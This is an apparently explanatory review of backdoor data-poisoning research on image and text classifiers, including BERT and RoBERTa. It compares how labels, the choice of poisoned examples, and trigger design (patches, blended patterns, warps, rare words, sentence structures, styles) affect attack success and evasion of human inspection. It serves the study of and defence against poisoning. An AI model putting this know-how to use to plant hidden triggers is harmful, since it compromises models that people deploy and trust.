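Poisoning a larger share of the data also tends to reduce clean accuracy, though often by very little. On handwritten digits, Khan and Abusager found changes of no more than 1.15 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a simple linear classifier with 20% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. In the text experiments with writing styles, clean accuracy stayed around 90% at every poisoning rate up to 10%.

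How the poisoned examples look can affect clean accuracy more than how many there are. In the face-recognition experiments with blended patterns, clean accuracy dropped most, from 97.83% to 95.59%, with 1,154 poisoned images whose pattern had an opacity of 2%. With the same number of images at 20% opacity, accuracy was 97.72%. At 2% opacity, a poisoned image is nearly identical to an ordinary photograph with the wrong name, so it probably acts partly as a labelling error.

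Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones also reduces the amount of clean training data. In the NasNet experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the poisoning rate rose, and Truong and colleagues point out that the network had fewer genuine trucks to learn from. Adding poisoned examples while keeping all the clean ones avoids this loss, so the two designs can give different clean accuracies at the same poisoning rate.

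## How labels and the choice of poisoned examples matter

Two training sets with the same number of poisoned examples can produce backdoors of very different strength, because strength also depends on whether the poisoned examples are labeled correctly, which images or texts carry the trigger, and which classes are involved.

### What counts as a correct label

A changed-label attack poisons examples from outside the target class and gives them the target label, while a clean-label attack poisons examples that already belong to the target class. If the target label is "speed limit", a changed-label attack could use a stop sign with a sticker on it, labelled "speed limit", and a clean-label attack could use a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it and its correct label.

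Abad and colleagues call an attack clean-label if it keeps the original labels, whereas Turner and colleagues require every poisoned example to look correctly labelled to a human. If someone alters a photograph of a bird until most people would see a frog, but leaves the label "bird", the attack is clean-label by the first definition but not by the second.

When Turner and colleagues altered their poisoned images more heavily, the attack worked better but the labels became less plausible. They therefore kept the alterations small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label.

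For text, *Kallima* (2022) requires that a poisoned example's label stay unchanged and that a human reader would still find it correct. Rewriting a text can break the second condition by changing its meaning, as with the film review that became praise for Polanski.

Human inspection is the more useful test, because clean-label attacks are meant to get past people who check the data. Turner and colleagues hid 100 changed-label images among 50,000 and used a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images to find unlikely labels. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them obviously mislabelled. When Turner and colleagues repeated the test with their own clean-label images, they found no clearly wrong labels among the 20 poisoned images that the classifier ranked as most suspicious.

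### Why correct labels weaken the attack

The simplified classifier shows why correct labels usually lower the success rate. A poisoned example raises the trigger weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target label. A stop sign's ordinary content contributed −5 to the score, but a typical image of the target class might contribute +5. In that case, p is already high without the trigger, so the example adds little to the trigger weight.

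| Poisoned example | Score from ordinary content | Probability of the target label without the trigger | Push on the trigger weight (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label | −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 |
| Correct label, ambiguous content | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Correct label, typical content | +5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

A typical clean-label example raises the trigger's weight only about 1/150 as much as a changed-label one. The difference is smaller in a real network, because the network has not yet learned the ordinary content when training starts, so the trigger at first helps with both kinds of example. But it soon stops helping with clean-label images that are easy to recognise.

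Turner and colleagues give the same explanation, and their CIFAR-10 experiments fit it. The BadNets patch was very effective when they added it to about 75 images and changed the labels. When they added it only to correctly labelled images, it was ineffective with fewer than 300 images, and its success rate rarely passed 50% even with 1,250.

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, checked whether this holds beyond CIFAR-10. They ran 768 image experiments using two networks, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST), and square triggers of several sizes and positions. When the poisoned images' labels were changed, 300 of these images were enough for a 100% success rate on both datasets. When the labels were left correct, the attack did worse, especially on Fashion-MNIST, where increasing the number of poisoned images from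 300 to 850 barely helped.

They suggest that clothing classes have distinctive features which networks learn easily, so the trigger adds little that helps classify the training images. They also suggest that the trigger carries more information in CIFAR-10's colour images than in Fashion-MNIST's greyscale ones. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, and they used only one target class per dataset.

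The text experiments by Koffas and colleagues give better evidence that ordinary content matters. The clean-label attack needed more poisoned data on news articles than on film reviews, especially with one of the two networks. Most words in a short news article are related to its topic, while a long review may contain only a few words that reveal the writer's opinion. A network trained on reviews therefore has fewer useful words to learn from besides the trigger. However, the reviews have two labels and the news articles four, and clean versions of the networks misclassified roughly 13% to 16% of reviews, so some of the measured success on reviews would have occurred without a backdoor. The researchers describe their findings as indications, not definitive conclusions.

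Gupta (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, reports that clean-label attacks on text, which keep the correct labels, often need up to ten times as much poisoned data as attacks that change them. The difference depends on the trigger and the texts. Correct labels make a given trigger harder to learn, but attacks that use them can still have a high success rate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, report a 95.72% success rate on CIFAR-10 with only 20 correctly labelled poisoned images.

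### Examples that are hard to learn

If a model learns the trigger poorly from images it recognises easily, it should learn it better from images that are harder to recognise. Turner and colleagues tested this by altering images of the target class before adding the trigger. In one version, they used an image-generating model to move each image slightly towards another class. In the other, they made small changes like those in adversarial examples. They poisoned one class at a time, using between 20 and all 5,000 of its training images.

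With 75 images altered in the second way, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. Clean accuracy didn't noticeably change, except when the whole target class was poisoned. The classifier then relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified every ordinary image of that class.

They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car images during training. With the trigger present, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same altered images, the loss stayed high throughout. This is good evidence that the classifier was using the trigger rather than just recognising the altered cars.

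Making an image harder to recognise does not always help, though. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to dog images, a little noise usually strengthened the attack, but a lot made it ineffective. They suggest that the classifier learns only a weak link between the trigger and the target label from an image with almost no recognisable content. That link is enough when the rest of the image is uninformative, but it fails on a clear photograph of a ship. If the training image has traits of another class, the classifier has to learn to give the target label despite contrary evidence, as it must when the attack is used.

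The simplified classifier behaves the same way. If the ordinary content contributes nothing to the score, a trigger weight of 5 already reduces the loss to 0.007. On a stop sign whose ordinary content contributes −5, the same weight gives a total score of zero and only a 50% probability of the target label.

Gupta found a similar benefit in text. Altering the poisoned texts to make them harder to classify meant that a clean-label attack needed as little as a fifth of the data.

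### Unequal contributions to the backdoor

Some unaltered images are also harder to learn than others, so poisoned examples may contribute unequally even if the trigger is the only change. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared randomly chosen images with images whose content was unusual for their class. They poisoned 10% of one target class, kept its labels correct, and trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows the attack success rates for one of their methods for choosing unusual images.

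| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, unusual | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Blended picture | 37.6% | 52.9% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| Wave pattern | 60.5% | 80.6% | 48.1% | 57.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of images to poison raised attack success by 15 to 47 points without reducing clean accuracy. The gains on traffic signs were only 5 to 9 points. Nguyen and colleagues report no spread for these figures. In a few of their other settings, doubling the number of poisoned images lowered success by about 2 points, so chance probably accounts for differences of that size, but it is a much less likely explanation for the large gains on CIFAR-10.

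They also tested Narcissus, a trigger optimised for clean-label attacks, on 25 CIFAR-10 images. Over three attacks, success averaged 13.1% with easy images, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with hard ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding rates were 1.9%, 90.4% and 95.8%. Random images did almost as well as hard ones there, perhaps because a random selection already contained enough hard images.

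Nguyen and colleagues selected the images without knowing which network would be trained on them. The same approach still raised the patch's success rate from 11.3% to 47.2% on a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, so the benefit seems to come largely from the images rather than from something specific to one network.

Poisoned examples also contribute unequally in changed-label attacks. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the most useful poisoned images came disproportionately from classes related to the target. When the target was "truck", their most common original class was "automobile". But random images drawn in the same class proportions worked no better than ordinary random ones, so the individual images mattered and not just their classes. The result doesn't fit a simple rule that poisoned images work best when their content most contradicts their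 new label, since automobiles look more like trucks than frogs do.

A defender can reduce the advantage of well-chosen examples without removing it. *SAGE* (2026) cleaned CIFAR-10 training sets poisoned in the way Nguyen and colleagues studied. After cleaning, the attacks still succeeded on 27.2% of triggered images with the patch, 34.0% with the wave pattern and 46.2% with the blended picture. Clean accuracy stayed above 94%. Another defence suppressed these attacks further, but clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

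### Evidence from text classifiers

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy made the same comparison for text. They tested all 48 combinations of four language models, three text collections and four triggers, with 2% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate averaged 42.2% with randomly chosen texts and 67.7% with texts that a separate classifier rated unlikely to belong to the target class. Random choice was the best, or tied for best, of the four selection methods tested in eight of the 48 combinations.

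The average gain of 25.5 points is probably too large, because some of the random-choice results look like failed training. In six combinations, random choice had a success rate of exactly 0%. In one of these, clean accuracy was 49.9% on a task with two labels, no better than guessing. In each of the other five, it was 86.0%, as it would be if the classifiers gave every text the same label. Results from a model that hasn't learned its ordinary task are weak evidence about whether random examples can teach a trigger. Without these six combinations, the averages are 48.2% and 67.7%, a gain of 19.5 points.

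Kirci and Gursoy's results also seem to contain a copying error. For the RoBERTa model with a sentence-structure trigger, the results for randomly chosen poisoned examples are identical on hate speech and short film reviews, with 24.3% attack success and 92.1% clean accuracy. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs.

The results on long film reviews are more trustworthy because all the classifiers trained on randomly poisoned reviews had normal clean accuracy. Choosing difficult reviews to poison raised the average success rate across the 16 combinations from 38.2% to 77.4%, though the effect varied widely. With inserted words as the trigger, success rose from 6.5% to 93.9% on BERT but fell from 6.1% to 5.3% on RoBERTa.

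The gain also depended on the kind of model. For the LSTM, success averaged 58.1% with random texts and 61.3% with difficult ones across all collections and triggers. Strong evidence shows that some examples contribute more than others, but a text that helps one model learn the trigger may make little difference to another.

### One source class or many

The source class is the true class of the images the attacker adds the trigger to. In a changed-label attack, the poisoned images can come from one source class or from every class except the target. Truong and colleagues compared these two options using the same number of poisoned images. The trigger was a black square on flower photographs and a wave pattern on CIFAR-10.

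| Network | Images | Success, one source class | Success, all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Flowers | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.72 |
| NasNet | Flowers | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.71 |
| NasNet-Mobile | Flowers | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.97 |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 0.73 |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 ± 0.11 | 0.85 |

In all six comparisons, drawing images from all other classes gave higher success than drawing them from one class, by 18 to 46 points. Truong and colleagues don't say what the figures after the ± sign measure. They could be standard deviations or standard errors, over different source classes or over repeated runs. Only the one-source results have them, so the other results may each come from a single run. In the paper's main experiments, average success rates for similar attacks using all other classes differed from those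 in the table by up to 10 points. The gaps between the two approaches are larger than that, but their exact size is uncertain.

Truong and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on images from many classes that all receive the same label. This is plausible because the trigger is then the only thing the poisoned images have in common. With one source class, the network could instead learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears on images of that class, such as tulips.

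The testing method may also explain part of the gap. The paper doesn't say whether the one-source networks were tested only on the class that supplied the poisoned images or on every class except the target. Testing on every class would require the networks to respond to the trigger on kinds of flowers that never carried it in training, which would likely lower their scores.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a clean-label attack on 20 ImageNet classes. Its success rate was 69.3 ± 14.8% when it aimed to change the label of one source class and was tested only on that class, but 30.7 ± 6.3% when it aimed to change the label of any class. Truong and colleagues found the opposite order, though the attacks also differ in other ways. The 2019 paper attributes the wide spread in the one-class results to some categories being easier to attack than others.

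A trigger learned from one source class often works on others too. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tested classifiers with a one-source backdoor by applying the trigger to images from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. Many of the classifiers assigned the target label to large numbers of images from some of these classes. The paper calls this collateral damage and attributes it to the similarity between those classes and the source class. Measuring success only on the source class would miss these errors.

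Reporting only the most vulnerable classes makes an attack look more reliable than it is. For a clean-label attack on traffic signs, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) averages the success rate over only the seven signs on which the trigger worked best, so the average is a poor estimate of the success rate on a randomly chosen sign.

### The target class

An attack's success also depends on the target class. Truong and colleagues found that trucks in CIFAR-10 and roses in the flower dataset were the hardest targets, although the choice of target had little effect on clean accuracy.

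In a clean-label attack, the target class also matters because all the poisoned examples come from it. Nguyen and colleagues used the wave pattern to poison 10% of each of four traffic-sign classes of different sizes, one class at a time.

| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Success, random images | Success, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.9% | 44.7% |
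| 300 | 30 | 1.7% | 24.4% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.3% | 27.8% |

The two larger classes were easier targets, as one would expect with more poisoned images. But the smallest class had higher success rates than the class twice its size, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation. The content of the classes or chance in training may also matter, but one result per setting is not enough to tell which.

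In some attacks, the choice of target class makes little difference. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), which uses reflections like those in a window pane as triggers, tried five target classes on the same traffic-sign collection, and success rates ranged only from 88.0% to 91.8%. The target may matter less when an attack already works well, because a stronger trigger can outweigh differences between classes. The collection has 43 classes, however, so the attack might still fail on some of the untested targets.

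## How the design of an image trigger changes the success rate

Two image triggers can have very different success rates even when the network and the number of poisoned images are the same. In face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues, one pair of glasses worked as a trigger almost every time and another hardly ever.

### Families of image triggers

Surveys sort image triggers mainly by how they change the picture. A patch, such as the BadNets square or sticker, replaces a small part of the image. A blended trigger mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image. A warp, as *BadPatches* (2025) describes it, moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) adds dynamic triggers, which differ from image to image. One such attack, SSBA, uses a neural network to hide a short string of text in each image as faint noise. *Backdoor Attacks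 and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists semantic triggers, which are ordinary objects such as glasses.

Wang and colleagues show three of these trigger families on one German traffic sign. The patch is a square in the lower right corner, the blended trigger is a Hello Kitty picture laid over the sign, and the warp is too slight for people to notice. The families overlap, since a warp also changes each image's pixels differently.

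The first image triggers were visible. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), researchers then tried to make triggers that people can't see and attacks that need less poisoned data. These two aims can conflict, because a fainter trigger is often harder for a network to learn.

### Opacity, brightness and contrast

The blending formula from the section on chance also gives the new value p of a single pixel:

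p = (1 − α)x + αt

Suppose a pixel's value is 200 in the photograph (x) and 50 in the trigger (t), on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The result is 185 at an opacity α of 10% and 50 at full opacity. A patch usually has full opacity, and Truong and colleagues add a mask to the formula so that pixels outside the patch keep their original values.

Rearranging the formula shows how much a pixel changes:

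p − x = α(t − x)

A trigger changes each pixel it covers by its opacity multiplied by the difference between the trigger and the original pixel, so a solid black patch on a black background changes nothing.

*BadPatches* sets the opacity of its blended trigger to 20%, which it describes as the usual balance between effectiveness and visibility. Truong and colleagues tested a range of opacities in 432 training runs, using two patterns that cover the whole image and the two hardest target classes, roses and trucks. Higher opacity could increase success substantially, and the attacks worked best when a person could clearly see the pattern.

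Wang and colleagues varied the pixel value of a square patch in the lower right corner. The patch was 2 pixels wide on handwritten digits and 3 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and they poisoned 5% of the training data. The table shows their results for a ResNet.

| Pixel value (0–255) | Digits, clean accuracy | Digits, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
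| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

In the digit images, the corner is black, so the patch's pixel value is also its contrast with the background. A patch with a value of 1 is almost invisible, but the network still gave the target label to 72% of triggered images. However, it also misclassified 18% of clean digits. Its poisoned images were nearly identical to clean images with other labels, so it probably gave the target label to some clean digits too. Part of the 72% may therefore come from general misclassification rather than detection of the patch.

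The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues say that the patch replaces the original pixels, so every value from 1 to 30 gives a nearly black square. If the original pixels have a value of 120, a patch value of 1 changes them by 119, and a patch value of 30 by only 90. Raising the patch value therefore reduces the contrast, yet the success rate nearly doubled. The trend would make sense if they had added the values to the original pixels, as their theory assumes, but they do not describe the experiment that way.

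### The size of a patch

The largest of these comparisons is *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023), by Abad and colleagues (a different paper from the 2025 review of defences with the same first author). They attacked AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the later layers. They replaced 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images with poisoned ones and changed the labels.

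Abad and colleagues tested square patches with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. The patches were black, white or green, and were placed in one of the corners or in the middle. They trained five models for each combination. They report a total of 11,120 backdoored models, which seems to include green patches on MNIST. But they say they tested green only on the colour images, which makes the total 9,920.

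Many of the failed attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 have a reported success rate of around 10%, which is probably what a network would score if it ignored the trigger. The paper's formula doesn't mention leaving out images that already belong to the target class, and with ten equally common classes, those images make up about 10% of the total. On TinyImageNet, such a network would score about 0.5%, and the failed attacks there are close to zero.

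Small differences in trigger size could decide whether an attack worked. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and a black patch in the bottom right corner, the success rate rose from about 40% to over 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. The networks received images enlarged to 128 pixels wide, so the patch grew from about 8 pixels to 10. In a similar case, the success rate against GoogLeNet rose from around 10% to more than 80%. AlexNet resisted most of these attacks, but in one setting on MNIST the success rate against it was near 10% with the smaller patches and 80% with the largest.

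Abad and colleagues conclude that the size of the trigger matters more than the poisoning rate. They varied both by a similar factor, since doubling a square's width quadruples its area and their highest poisoning rate is four times the lowest. But the effect of each depends on the other. More poisoned data sometimes raised the success rate dramatically with small patches, but made almost no difference with large ones because success was already high. Their conclusion therefore applies to the sizes and rates they tested, and a study with far fewer poisoned images could reach a different one.

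### Position and colour

No position or colour worked best everywhere. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches smaller than 8% did about equally well in any corner and worse in the middle, while at 8% the position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, however, corner patches mostly failed on every network, and success rose sharply when the patch was in the middle.

Contrast between the patch and its background explains the results on digits well. A black patch in a black corner leaves the image unchanged, so the network trains on wrongly labelled digits with no trigger to learn. White patches in the same corners worked. In the middle of the image, where the digit's white strokes cross a black background, neither colour stands out reliably, and patches of both colours had no effect until they were 8% wide.

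Abad and colleagues suggest that position mattered differently on TinyImageNet because its objects are usually not centred, unlike those in the other two datasets. This could explain why the middle was not a bad place for a patch, but not why the corners were so much worse. The corners of CIFAR-10 photographs vary too, yet patches placed there worked.

Experiments with green patches show that a trigger's success depends on more than contrast in brightness. Abad and colleagues picked a medium green at random to avoid the extremes of black and white. On many photographs, this green changes the pixels less than black or white would. Even so, small patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images generally worked only when they were green, and on TinyImageNet a large green patch in a corner raised success from around zero to as much as 40%. Photographs contain many dark shadows and bright highlights,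 so a uniform square of one particular green may be more distinctive. That would fit the theory that triggers work best where clean data vary little, but Abad and colleagues did not measure how common each colour was.

The best trigger colour can also depend on the target label. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) studied classifiers that sort photographs of celebrities by hair colour. They used federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. Two of the ten participants were attackers. The researchers used an image-editing model to add black or white masks and sunglasses to the faces, and kept everything else about the attack the same. The table shows the average success rates and standard deviations.

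| Trigger | Target "blond", black object | Target "blond", white object | Target "black", black object | Target "black", white object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 84.7 ± 11.1% | 91.7 ± 2.1% | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 91.3 ± 4.2% |
| Sunglasses | 87.9 ± 4.4% | 94.1 ± 2.3% | 96.6 ± 1.4% | 93.0 ± 1.1% |

White trigger objects worked better when the target was blond hair, and black objects worked better when it was black hair. The same was true in four more comparisons with a stronger attack and a defence on the server. Some of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, but all eight are in the same direction, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect. Herath and colleagues put the gain at about 3 to 7 percentage points, although the differences in their tables range from 2.8 to 14.3.

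A trigger that resembles the target class may work partly because of what the classifier has already learned. A black mask might make even a clean model slightly more likely to predict "black hair". The tables contain no baseline rate, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from this effect and how much from a stronger backdoor.

### Four patterns compared

Truong and colleagues compared four patterns on three networks. Two were solid black squares, one always in the same place and the other at a random position in each image. On the flower photographs, each square was about a tenth as wide as the image. The third, a sine pattern, consists of soft grey waves across the whole image. The fourth, a low-variance pattern, also covers the whole image, and they built it from the kinds of detail in which the training images differ least. They set the opacity of the sine pattern to 10%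 and that of the low-variance pattern to 50%, which they judged to be as high as they could go before the change became completely obvious.

Each run targeted a different class and replaced 10% of that class with poisoned images from the other classes. The table shows the success rates averaged over all possible target classes, with one run for each.

| Images | Network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine | Low-variance |
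|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the sine pattern had a 90% success rate and the low-variance pattern 55% on the same network. The ranking changed on flowers, where the sine pattern reached only 24% on that network, far behind the squares. The CIFAR-10 runs may have benefited from having more poisoned images, about 300 each compared with 67 to 98 for flowers. But with ResNet-50, the fixed square did no better on CIFAR-10 than on flowers, so the extra poisoned images probably don't explain the whole gap.

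Moving the square around lowered success in all six rows, by 7 to 24 points. Abad and colleagues also found that position affected success, although a network that slides its filters over the whole image can in principle find a square anywhere. They suggest that networks sometimes learn where a feature appears as well as what it looks like.

The theory that favours directions in which clean data vary little doesn't quite cover the low-variance pattern, so the pattern's weak results may not contradict it. The theory assumes that a trigger shifts an otherwise unchanged image, but blending at 50% opacity also halves the photograph's contrast. Differences in opacity complicate the other comparisons too, because the table compares particular versions of the four triggers, and a stronger or fainter version of any might have ranked differently.

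Truong and colleagues report that the choice of pattern had very little effect on clean accuracy, which is true of most of their results. However, the ResNet-50 networks that learned the sine pattern well on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 69%, compared with 74% for each of the other patterns. NasNet's clean accuracy did not drop with the sine pattern.

### Whether less visible triggers are less reliable

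The results on opacity suggest that triggers work less often when they are harder to see. Abad and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their patches with SSBA and WaNet, two attacks that make slight changes to the whole image. With 2% of the data poisoned, the highest success rate was 99% for patches, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. WaNet's result may be no better than complete failure if the count included images that already belonged to the target class.

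They warn that such triggers may be impractical for an attacker who can alter only a little data. That conclusion depends on their having retrained only part of each network. Tajalli and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch and got much higher success rates. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on four sets of photographs, including Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes. BppAttack reduces the number of colour shades in an image, a change that people can hardly see.

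| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 5% | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| WaNet (warp) | 5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| BppAttack (fewer shades) | 5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 73.6% |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended picture | 0.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
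| WaNet (warp) | 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 95.3% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack (fewer shades) | 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 69.5% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

With 5% of the data poisoned, the two nearly invisible triggers worked almost as well as the patch in seven of eight cases. Evidently, a trigger doesn't have to be easy for people to see for a network to learn it. The change can be tiny at every pixel if it follows a consistent pattern that ordinary images lack.

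The trade-off is clearer with less poisoned data, where the patch had the highest success rate on every set of photographs and BppAttack failed almost completely on two of them. Tajalli and colleagues had already allowed for this on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 2% of the data instead of 0.3% for the two nearly invisible triggers, because networks have trouble learning such triggers at low poisoning rates. The attacks that use these two triggers also assume that the attacker controls the training process, whereas BadNets and the blended picture require control of only some of the data.

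WaNet could also be further behind the patch than these single runs suggest, since its success varied so much in the repeated runs.

More visible triggers don't always succeed more often, even when little of the data is poisoned. WaNet changes images less than the blended picture does, but it succeeded slightly more often on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet at the same poisoning rate. Adap-Patch uses visible patches, yet it succeeded only 20.2% of the time on Imagenette with 5% of the data poisoned.

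### Visibility to people and traces inside the network

Which of two triggers counts as more visible can depend on the measure. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues added up the changes to all pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The total was 13.2 for the BadNets patch and 24.6 for BppAttack, so the patch changed the image less overall. But the largest change to any one value was 0.81 for the patch and only 0.02 for BppAttack. A few strongly altered pixels can stand out more than thousands of slightly altered ones.

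Tajalli and colleagues also looked for two kinds of traces of the backdoor inside the trained network. Triggered images may form a separate group in the network's internal values. The weights may also show a trace, when a few parts of the network react unusually strongly to the trigger or have an unusually strong influence on the answer. The study ranked the attacks on each kind of trace from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and averaged the ranks over its datasets and poisoning rates. The last column gives the success rate on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

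| Attack | Trigger | Change to the image | Trace in internal values | Trace in the weights | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Blend | blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 99.8% |
| WaNet | warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 98.5% |
| BppAttack | fewer shades | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 99.8% |
| Adap-Patch | patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 30.1% |
| Grond | optimised noise | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 92.9% |
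| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 100% |

BppAttack changes the image least, but its traces inside the network are about as large as those of the BadNets patch. Grond, designed to reduce traces in the weights, leaves the faintest ones there, but it changes the image more than BppAttack does. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, triggers that changed images less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

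A nearly invisible trigger doesn't leave an equally faint trace, plausibly because it has to outweigh everything else in the image to change the label. The network must therefore turn a small difference between pixels into a large difference between scores. The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, because the attacks differ in much more than visibility. In some of them, the attacker also controls the training and uses that control to hide the backdoor.

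A small trace can also mean that the backdoor barely works. In the repeated WaNet runs, the two networks with the weakest backdoors also had the smallest traces. To check whether such failures had distorted the comparison, Tajalli and colleagues left out every setting with a success rate below 60%, and then every one below 80%. BppAttack still changed images least, Adap-Patch still had the smallest traces in the internal values, and Grond still had the smallest in the weights. The 80% cut-off left only one setting each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so their places in that ranking are less certain.

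## How the design of a text trigger changes the success rate

Attackers can make an image trigger fainter by lowering its opacity, but they can't make a text trigger fainter because a word is either in a review or not.

Text classifiers work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token and calculates with those. The LSTM that Dai and Chen attacked used whole words, with 100 numbers for each. BERT can also split words into pieces, so "worldwide" might become "world" and "wide". In *BFClass*, which presents a method for removing poisoned texts from training data, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) warn that harmless words that share a piece with the trigger word can also push the classifier towards the target label.

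Even a small change to a text, such as a stray "mn" in the middle of a sentence, is usually easy to see, whereas a slight shift in an image's colours can go unnoticed. Rewriting the whole text can hide the trigger better, but it may also change the meaning and therefore the correct label.

### Four families of text triggers

Most experiments use a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used rare words and also changed the model's weights directly, whereas the attacks compared below only poison the training data. Dai and Chen introduced the fixed sentence. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure, and *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a writing style.

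A structure or style trigger requires a second model to rewrite the text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual structure trigger as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate, a pattern that is uncommon in ordinary writing. An example is "When the film ended, the audience left." For style triggers, a style-transfer model makes the text resemble the Bible or poetry.

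The table shows what each kind of trigger did to one line from a film review, "well-shot but badly written tale set in a future ravaged by dragons".

| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare word | "… tale set in mn a future …" |
| Fixed sentence | "… set in a I watch this 3D movie future …" |
| Sentence structure | "although the story of the war was destroyed, the story of death was …" |
| Bible style | "… grievously written a tale in a time to come, wherein dragons are" |

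Inserting a trigger word or sentence leaves the reviewer's opinion intact, and the version rewritten in the style of the Bible keeps the complaint about the writing. The version rewritten to fit a trigger sentence structure drops both the praise and the complaint, and mentions a war that isn't in the original review.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used a language model to score how similar film reviews with triggers were to the originals in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, where identical texts score 100. The average score was 93 when the trigger was rare words, 84 for a fixed sentence, 66 for a sentence structure and 59 for a writing style. The low score for style may partly reflect unusual vocabulary, since rewriting a text in an archaic style can change many of its words but keep its meaning.

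### Success rates on the same model and texts

Cui and colleagues also compared how well the four kinds of trigger worked on BERT. They used SST-2, a collection of film-review snippets averaging 19 words, and poisoned 10% of the 6,920 training texts.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 91.2% | 100% | 12.3% |
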